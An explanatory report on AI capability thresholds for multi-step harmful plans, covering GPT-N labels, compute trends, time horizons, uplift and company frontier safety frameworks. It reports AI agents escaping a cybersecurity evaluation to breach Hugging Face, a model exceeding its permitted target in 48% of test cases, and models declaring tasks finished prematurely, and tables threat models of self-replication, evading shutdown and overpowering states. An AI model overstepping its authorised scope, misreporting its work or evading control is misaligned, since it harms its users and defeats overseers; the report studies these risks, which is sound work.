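# Capability Thresholds for Multi-Step Harmful Plans: GPT-5-Level, GPT-7-Level and Superhuman AI

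## What GPT-5-level, GPT-7-level and superhuman mean

GPT-5-level, GPT-7-level and superhuman are informal labels for how capable an AI model is. The first two come from GPT, the series of language models that OpenAI has released since 2018, but people apply them to any model of about the same ability, whoever builds it. A superhuman AI outperforms the best human experts at the abilities in question. The labels appear mostly in arguments about risk, as shorthand for the more exact question of which harmful plans a model could carry out from start to finish.

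Most serious harms require a multi-step plan, a sequence of dependent actions that must nearly all succeed. Someone who wants to steal a company's data has to get into its network, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, find the files and take them out unnoticed. A model that is excellent at getting into networks but poor at finding the files would fail to steal the data. OpenAI distinguished between skill at individual steps and skill at whole attacks when it described GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in the summer of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the company described the model as better at finding and fixing software flaws than at reliably attacking well-defended targets from start to finish on its own.

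### Basic terms

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a specific harm becomes feasible and stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define such thresholds in their safety frameworks, as Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The harm has to be specified because a threshold depends on a threat model, which describes who causes the harm, what steps they take and what defences they face. The same AI model may be past the threshold for breaking into a small firm with outdated software but well short of the threshold for breaking into a bank.

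In some threat models, a person misuses the AI. That person supplies the intention and whatever else the model lacks, such as money, patience or physical labor. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the AI raises the person's chance of success above what other tools already allow. The Center for AI Safety cites a New York Times report that the terrorist group Boko Haram has used AI to build weapons and plan attacks.

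In other threat models, the AI acts on its own towards a goal nobody gave it, and must find resources itself or get them from people. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that AI had autonomously carried out an attack on its systems from start to finish. The attack came from OpenAI agents that had gone outside a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in none, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the newer model. Astra is also better at carrying out attacks, so a newer model can be more capable of carrying out a plan but less likely to start one.

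Toh and Jain rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 0 a system only responds to prompts. At level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints, at level 3 it works for extended periods with delegated authority, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify its own deployment. They would restrict access to a system at level 3 or 4 even if its capability scores alone would not justify doing so.

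A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, often counted in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Training compute is the computation the developer uses beforehand to create the model. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability with prompts, tools and compute. A model can look weaker than it is if elicitation is poor or compute is limited.

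### The compute ladder

The numbers in the labels were at first a fair guide to scale. OpenAI multiplied its training compute by around 100 with each whole-numbered generation before GPT-5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Abilities also rose visibly with each generation, so it was natural to talk about GPT-6 or GPT-7 years before anyone could build them.

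In a 2024 Astral Codex Ten post, *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, Scott Alexander estimated what extending the GPT series would take. By his figures, GPT-2 cost $40,000 to train, GPT-3 $4 million and GPT-4 $100 million, and an estimate he called extremely unreliable put GPT-5 at $2.5 billion. Each model therefore cost between 25 and 100 times as much as the last. Alexander used a working figure of 30 times per generation for money, computing power and electricity, so GPT-7 would take 30 × 30 = 900 times the resources of GPT-5.

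The table gives Alexander's figures for cost and energy. Both compute columns start from his estimate of 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The first uses his multiple of 30, and the second uses the historical multiple of 100.

| Generation | Training cost | Training energy (gigawatt-hours) | Compute at 30× per generation | Compute at 100× per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $100 million | 50 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
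| GPT-5 | $2.5 billion | 1,500 | 3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| GPT-6 | $75 billion | 45,000 | 9 × 10^27 | 10^29 |
| GPT-7 | $2 trillion | about 1.3 million | 2.7 × 10^29 | 10^31 |

A six-month training run that uses 45,000 gigawatt-hours needs about 10 gigawatts of continuous power, half the output of the Three Gorges Dam in China. GPT-7 would need fifteen such dams. Alexander assumed that training text would grow as the square root of compute, or about 5.5-fold per generation. At that rate, GPT-7 would still need quadrillions of tokens, far more text than exists. He presented these estimates as very rough and lowered them somewhat because chips and algorithms keep improving. He used "GPT-6" and "GPT-7" to mean models a full generation apart, as GPT-4 was from GPT-3, regardless of what OpenAI names its models.

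Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), in its update of 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 900-fold increase would take ln 900 / ln 5, or about 4.2 years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, fourfold to sixfold a year, gives a range of 3.8 to 4.9 years. Counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025, 4.2 years ends in the autumn of 2029.

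The result depends more on the size of a generation than on the growth rate. If each generation is a hundredfold increase in compute, as it was historically, two generations are a 10,000-fold increase, which would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth a year. Growth may also slow. Part of it has come from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects longer runs to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, a limit that developers may reach by about 2027. Without that factor, annual growth would fall from fivefold to roughly 3.6-fold, and a 900-fold increase would take 5.3 years, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

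### Where the ladder broke

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* checks whether the extra compute had its usual effect. It uses a scaling law, which is a formula relating a model's performance to the computation, data or size used in training. This one is fitted to eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Extrapolated from GPT-4, the formula predicts scores about the same as GPT-4.5's or slightly lower.

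GPT-4.5 was on trend but still disappointed, because other developers had found cheaper ways to reach the same performance. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. This is his reading of the company's view, not a test result, but it fits what OpenAI did next.

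Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if the old trend had continued. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor. The reason is post-training, the later phase in which a developer trains the model further on selected problems. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and extra post-training began to improve performance unusually well for the compute it used. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance for $20 million and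 $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could spare under pressure from competitors, so it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was still rising, from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

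Ranking models by training compute thus no longer gave the same order as ranking them by ability. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, with less training compute. Epoch AI observes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly beat the competition. The phrase "900 times GPT-5" is also now ambiguous, since the real GPT-5 and the GPT-5 in Alexander's table represent different amounts of training compute.

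Epoch AI expected the detour to be short and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Public information about GPT-6 Astra suggests that it did. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics processors, but the total compute can't be calculated without the length of the run. Astra also seems very unlikely to be the GPT-6 of the ladder, because Alexander's version draws 10 gigawatts and the largest AI data centres of 2026 are only approaching one.

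### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

| Release | Model |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

GPT-5 is a family of models with a router. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a general model for most requests, a "thinking" variant for harder ones, and a system that picks between them. Two people who both say "GPT-5-level" may therefore mean different models. GPT-5.6 Sol also has more than one release date, because it went first to selected partners, at the US government's request, and reached the public about two weeks later.

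Since GPT-6, OpenAI has used the name Astra for its most capable models and Sol for cheaper everyday ones. OpenAI has not released GPT-6.1 Astra. It cancelled the planned October release after internal tests found that the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorization (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). OpenAI did release a third model of that generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, after GPT-6.1 Sol and before GPT-6.2.

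As of early December 2026, OpenAI has not released a GPT-7, so the label refers to a hypothetical system, and its interpretations imply dates years apart. OpenAI took 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6, and at that pace a product called GPT-7 would arrive in the autumn of 2027. On the trend above, a training run with 900 times GPT-5's compute is due two years after that, and one with 10,000 times GPT-5's compute would come later still. Writers who discuss GPT-7-level AI usually mean the ladder, but readers have to work out which meaning applies, particularly in arguments from before August 2025.

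### Other ways to measure a level

Governments have set thresholds by training compute rather than GPT level, and Toh and Jain cite the two best-known examples. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

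The advantage of such a threshold is that a developer knows before training starts which side a model will fall on. Its weakness, which GPT-5 exposed, is that models can improve a great deal over GPT-4 without coming near the American threshold. On Alexander's figure, three times GPT-4's compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and most of the best models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 stayed below that. Toh and Jain call compute a coarse proxy whose relationship to capability changes as algorithms improve. They would use it only as a minimum threshold and rely on direct tests of dangerous abilities for the cases that matter.

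Composite indices average a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. They measure performance directly, but the average can hide large differences on individual benchmarks. On one such index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 at its launch and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9, which suggests almost no improvement. But on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8%. OpenAI had changed two settings for Astra's run, which it says were not aimed at the test, and these changes are unlikely to account for a gap of that size. Brockman called Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

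An index score also depends on inference compute. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model at 43 on its lowest effort setting and 57 on its highest. That 14-point gap is much larger than the 0.3 points between Astra and Sol at launch. (The top score is also lower than the 61.2 in the launch announcement, presumably because the firm has since revised the index.) A model's level therefore depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend, and analysts will have to assume a higher level when the threat is a wealthy state than when it is a lone amateur.

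Time horizons are the measure most relevant to plans, because they measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives early versions of GPT-4 a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 121 minutes, and GPT-5 214 minutes. By this measure, a GPT-5-level model succeeds half the time on software and research tasks that take a skilled person around three and a half hours. Estimating how it would do on a plan with many such tasks in a row requires a separate calculation.

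These numbers are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to new testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% from 138 minutes, although the model had not changed. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The tasks are also weighted heavily towards software, and a model's time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of how long it could keep up a deception or run a laboratory.

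### A fixed level gets cheaper

Suppose evaluators agree that GPT-5-level models are past the threshold for some harm. That level stays the same, but the number of people who can reach it grows, partly because of hardware. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to figures Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost about $670 in a year and $450 in two, even if the model never improves.

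New models can cut the cost much faster than new chips do. According to OpenAI's figures in Riley's report, GPT-6.2 Astra came eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and beat it by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at under a third of the cost. At a lower price, more attackers can afford to try, and each can try more times. A plan that works one time in fifty is unattractive at $10,000 a try but much more attractive at $100, provided that failed attempts do not alert the defender.

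Abilities also spread to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI concludes in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that whatever appears at the frontier will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, partly through open models small enough for a personal computer. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, cut off an abuser or withdraw the model, but Toh and Jain point out that it can do none of this with copies that people have downloaded. They also cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200.

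A threshold therefore has two dates. The leading developers' models cross it first, under supervision, and perhaps a year later anybody's models can. The later date matters more for misuse by people with little money. For a model that acts on its own inside the company that built it, the relevant date may come before any public release.

### Superhuman at what?

"Superhuman" is on a different scale from the GPT-N labels because it compares a model with people, not with other models. It has to be judged separately for each ability, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division.

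The term "superhuman" is easy to confuse with artificial general intelligence (AGI). *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition covers work across the economy and compares systems with humans in general. A system could therefore meet it while performing worse than the best specialists in every field. Surpassing every living mathematician, on the other hand, would not be enough to qualify. Brockman said at Astra's launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether the model qualified.

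AI has already solved a mathematics problem that the best experts could not. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old. According to the Center for AI Safety, hundreds of professional mathematicians had failed to solve it. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though that baseline does not represent the best human experts.

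Performance in computer security is less uniform, even within one model, so a single label for Astra's level would have to cover very different results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws during training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. During that evaluation, Astra also discovered and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework that require added safeguards.

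Astra's other results vary just as widely: 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 49.3% on an internal test of medicinal chemistry, 41.4% on AutomationBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a genetics test. OpenAI's table gives no expert scores for these tests, and some may be so hard that experts would do worse than Astra. For example, 37.1% on GeneBench Pro may be higher than any geneticist would score. We can therefore tell from these percentages that Astra is uneven, but not whether it is better or worse than the specialists in each field.

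There is more direct evidence of weakness in seeing a job through. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops and of the models declaring tasks finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some of the reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that the models could still improve. A competent professional seldom stops halfway and reports the work as done. When the stages of a plan depend on one another, this failing can outweigh a superhuman score at any one stage.

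## Working back from a harmful outcome to the abilities it needs

To judge whether a model's weaknesses would stop a harmful plan, analysts start from the harm and work backwards. They identify who would try to cause it, what that actor would have to do, and which part the actor could not manage without AI. This gives them a specific ability that testers can look for in a model, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to follow them.

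In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, intern Carter Musheno compares this to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are the expertise, money, materials and access needed to reach it. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add others. The height of the gate represents how hard the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be.

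### The method in six steps

Theft of a company's customer records makes a simple example.

1. Name the outcome, the actor and the defences. A small criminal group wants the records. The company installs security updates promptly and pays a specialist firm to watch its network for intruders.
2. List the stages. The group has to get into the network, reach the machine that holds the records, copy them out before anyone notices, and sell them.
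3. Mark the stages the actor can already manage. The group has broken into company networks before and has a buyer for the records.
4. Find the stage that blocks the plan. Nobody in the group can move through a monitored network without setting off an alarm.
5. State the ability that would unblock it. A model would have to guide the group through such a network, or do the work itself, without alerting the monitoring firm.
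6. Choose a test for that ability. Testers could build a cyber range, which is a simulated network, with similar monitoring. They could then compare how often people at the group's level of skill reach the records with the model and without it.

The answer depends on the actor and the defences. If one member of the group already knew how to avoid the alarms, no stage would block the plan, and the model could at most make the theft faster or cheaper. If nobody was watching the network, the group would need much less help. Some plans have several blocked stages, and a model that unblocks one achieves nothing until the actor gets past the rest.

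### Which abilities deserve a threshold

Analysts could go through these steps for thousands of possible harms, and most of the results would not justify costly precautions. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria for picking out the ones that do. He calls such an ability a tripwire. A developer commits in advance to having strong safeguards in place once a model has the ability, and to delaying the model if they are not ready. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which makes commitments of this kind.)

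A good tripwire is an ability with a plausible threat model, meaning that an AI with the ability would add to the risks society already faces if its developer released it widely without safeguards. The necessary safeguards must also be difficult to put in place, because a developer can adopt a quick and cheap one when the risk appears, without planning years ahead.

Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He counts only the damage that would remain after society had reacted, which rules out many harms that look serious at first. AI that is excellent at fraud might not qualify, because early losses would lead banks to spend more on detection.

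The last two criteria are that the ability might arrive fairly soon and that its description is precise enough to guide what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, a limit eval might have a model guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as the real one. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory ran a comparable test on people, the Nth Country Experiment, which asked physicists with new PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information, to find out how easily such weapons might spread.

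Limit evals are slow and expensive, so they are mainly useful for guiding the design of cheaper tests. If a model fails at something the limit eval requires, it would very probably fail the limit eval too, so testers can stop there. Passing a cheaper test shows very little about whether the model is dangerous. Even passing the limit eval would not prove that the model could cause the harm in the real world, but testers would have no practical test left to show that it couldn't. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

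OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks that the company tracks most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, three conditions that resemble Karnofsky's. It must also be new, meaning that the same actor could not have caused the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. This excludes slow harms that society could still correct, which Karnofsky's criteria would include if the total damage was large enough.

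Once a threshold exists, evaluators have to decide what to report about a model. CSIS proposes six measures:

- the harmful outcome and its threshold
- the actor and what that actor already has
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same ability would also strengthen the defence

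An ordinary benchmark score covers none of these. It measures how well a model does a task, and someone still has to connect the task to a plan.

### Why uplift matters more than skill

A model can be better than most experts at a task and still make no difference to whether a harm occurs. Its effect depends on its uplift, which is how much it raises a particular actor's chance of success. As an invented example, suppose three people use the same model. A specialist who would have succeeded 60% of the time without it now succeeds 65% of the time, an uplift of 5 percentage points. A novice goes from 1% to 20%, an uplift of 19 points. Another novice stays at zero because they have no way of getting the materials.

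Novices also far outnumber specialists. Karnofsky points out that few people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer have the expertise and would want to use it. A model that could stand in for the expertise would remove that limit and leave only motive.

Evidence from biology suggests that a model's skill can far exceed the uplift it gives people in the laboratory. According to results compiled by CSIS, frontier models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests by 2025. In one study, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 34% of the model group would have. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025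 models did not significantly affect whether people completed multi-stage work. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, the contrast suggests that a good written protocol is a poor guide to whether its author could carry it out.

The size of the uplift depends on what evaluators compare the model with. For biological threats, OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing it with a world where the best models are those of 2023. These fixed baselines help evaluators notice gains that build up over several models. If each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 3 percentage points over the model before it, no model looks dangerous next to its predecessor, but after six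 of them the chance has gone up by 18 points.

An AI that acts on its own, rather than helping a person, has to manage every stage itself or get people to do the ones it can't. This is easier in a cyberattack than elsewhere because the whole operation can take place online, with no physical work. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's models found a way out of their test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges and moved between systems.

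### The thresholds that companies use

Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but in September 2026 the company still applied its definitions in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI intends to revise the framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and was already rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

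OpenAI summarized its two levels as High, for abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open unprecedented ones. A model needs strong safeguards before release if it reaches High, and while still in development if it reaches Critical.

| Threshold | Actor | What the model makes possible | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: OpenAI, High | Not specified | Automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Little during the automated part |
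| Cyber: OpenAI, Critical | Not specified | Working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish | At most, set a general goal |
| Cyber: Google, uplift level 1 | Not specified | "High impact cyber attacks" that add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified |
| Biological: OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creation of known biological or chemical threats | The physical work |
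| Biological: OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or an AI with laboratory equipment | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full production of a threat by the AI | Expert work in the first case, nothing in the second |
| Biological: Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining, and then deploying, potentially catastrophic weapons | The physical work |
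| Biological: Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | Work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists | Everything except the specialist's part |
| Biological: Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Most or all of the physical work |
| AI research: OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers | As much help as a very good mid-career engineer would give each of them | Direct the research |
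| AI research: OpenAI, Critical | AI | Fully automated research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Little or nothing |
| AI research: Anthropic | AI, alone or with staff | Replacement of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubled rate of AI progress | Nothing in the first case, an unspecified share in the second |
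| AI research: Google, acceleration | Developers who use AI | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | An unspecified share |
| AI research: Google, automation | AI | Full automation of any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Nothing in that team's work |

Google's biological level also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and both of Anthropic's biological levels also cover chemical weapons. Anthropic lists no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

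In OpenAI's cyber definitions, a hardened target is one with strong protection. A model can reach Critical either by performing particular stages of an attack, finding zero-days and building working exploits for them, or by devising and carrying out a whole attack "given only a high level desired goal". It can therefore reach Critical without having shown that it can complete a long plan, and OpenAI explained its rating of Astra in terms of finding and exploiting flaws. Both examples under High involve automation, so it is unclear whether the definition would cover a model that made skilled human attackers several times faster without replacing them.

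OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not name an actor. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, repeats the wording of the High threshold almost exactly but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". That makes the threshold easier to test, since testers know whose chances of success to measure.

The companies' biological thresholds differ in the stages they cover and the actors they consider. OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's covers both obtaining a weapon and deploying it, so a model that helped with production but not deployment could pass OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's. Google defines its actors by their resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic define novices by their training. A wealthy group with only basic technical training would fit OpenAI's definition of novices but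 might have too much money for Google's category.

Anthropic has also changed the actor in its threshold for more advanced weapons. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could greatly help moderately resourced state programs. The 2026 policy instead describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs. This smaller actor starts with fewer of the abilities it needs, so the model has to supply more of them.

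The companies set thresholds for AI research, which involve no attacker, because they worry that AI could accelerate this research and bring all the other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. They disagree on how much acceleration is too much. OpenAI's Critical level requires roughly five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is twice the pace it would see without significant help from AI, and an expected doubling is enough. Google's acceleration level applies when a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so the acceleration must already have happened.

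Definitions of severe harm vary, even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's legal framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and its threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least comparable to COVID-19. In 2026, Google added a lower tier, with milder precautions, for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

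OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for long-range autonomy, the ability that matters most for a multi-step plan. OpenAI defines it as carrying out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for a High-level harm, without human direction. It is listed as a research category because its threat models are not yet mature enough to measure against. If a model is High or Critical in some other area, OpenAI requires a separate report on safeguards against the model acting on its own.

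### Five outcomes compared

The table works backwards from five harms. The entries combine the companies' definitions with inference about which stage would hold the actor up.

| Outcome | Actor | Blocking stage | Ability needed | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a biological weapon | A person or small group with basic technical training | Practical work that normally takes an experienced specialist | Expert advice throughout a long project, including help when something goes wrong | Materials, equipment, money, time and physical labour |
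| Intrusion into a weakly defended network | A criminal with little technical skill | Joining known techniques into a complete attack | Choosing, running and correcting each step with little guidance | Internet access, a small computing budget and a way to profit |
| Attack on a hardened target | A moderately resourced state, or an AI acting on its own | Finding a way in that the defenders don't know about, and then staying hidden | Discovering and exploiting zero-days, and adapting to the defences during a long operation | A larger computing budget, knowledge of the target and sometimes an insider |
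| Self-sustaining replication | An AI acting on its own | Keeping copies running while people try to shut them down | Copying itself, acquiring resources and evading detection | A copy of its own parameters, suitable hardware, and steady income or stolen computing |
| Overpowering states | An AI, probably in many copies and perhaps with human allies | Taking and holding power against organized resistance | Outperforming the best experts at most complex projects, undetected and against countermeasures | Physical force, factories, energy, and the cooperation of people or machines |

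For attacks on hardened targets, Karnofsky proposes a tripwire at the point where a model could raise a moderately resourced state's technical operations to the level of the top intelligence services. The tripwire covers only remote operations, so a state that needs to recruit an insider or get physically close to the target must still rely on people.

The difficulty of one stage of replication depends on how the developer released the model. A model kept only on its developer's servers has to copy its parameters out past the company's security. An open-weight model can skip this stage because its parameters are already public. Either model would still have to find and pay for computing power and survive attempts to shut it down. OpenAI lists autonomous replication as another research category and would start tracking it formally if the threat became clear enough.

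No company has set a threshold for a model's ability to overpower states. The closest is the highest loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's legal framework, which describes a model that surpasses the most expert humans at most complex projects, can hide from monitoring, and can acquire resources "against active countermeasures". Such a model would be very hard to control, but it would still have no army, and researchers disagree about how much that would limit it.

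### When defences change

A threshold depends on the defender as well as the attacker, so it can move even if the models don't change. If a company with outdated software installs its updates, an intruder can no longer rely on known flaws and has to find new ones. The blocking stage is then harder, and only a more capable model would complete it.

Karnofsky writes that "No AI risk is only about AI" and gives biological weapons as an example. Restrictions on key materials, or on the companies that make DNA to order, could keep the risk low even if models gave expert advice. Defences can also lapse or fall behind. The US Department of Health and Human Services released a framework for screening DNA orders in 2023, but CSIS reports that an update due in August 2025 is still unfinished a year later. A novice who can easily get materials needs less help from a model.

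AI can raise the capability threshold for an attack by strengthening defences. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July breach, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. But a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can exploit the flaw until then. Karnofsky worries that AI could produce valuable exploits faster than defenders could respond. He cites NotPetya, a 2017 attack that relied largely on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

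Google considers the prospects for defence when it decides how closely to guard a model's parameters. State attackers might want to steal a model with strong cyber abilities, but Google expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, so it thinks the most costly security is unwarranted. For biological and similar threats, it warns that some defences are hard to build and that a leak could be highly damaging.

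A developer can also move a model past a threshold by relying on it more and giving it more access. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have moderate skill at autonomous work and deception. A model with that skill would be below the threshold as a chatbot but could cross it if the company let it help train its successor.

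### Why one general level cannot rank every harm

Harms don't all fall on a single scale, with a GPT-5-level model past some of them and a GPT-7-level model past more. A few do have a natural order. For example, an AI that can attack hardened targets from start to finish can almost certainly break into weakly defended ones. But attacking hardened targets and giving laboratory advice have no such order. Two models could have the same average benchmark score, with one past the threshold for attacking hardened targets and the other past the threshold for giving laboratory advice.

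Physical resources complicate the ranking further. A model may be able to explain how to enrich uranium, but an ordinary user has no centrifuges or fissile material. In a 2025 paper summarized by CSIS, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argued that AI could lower technical knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants. The same model would then be valuable to such a state even though it is useless to an ordinary user. A more capable model might widen that gap, since it would help the state further while the user would still have no uranium.

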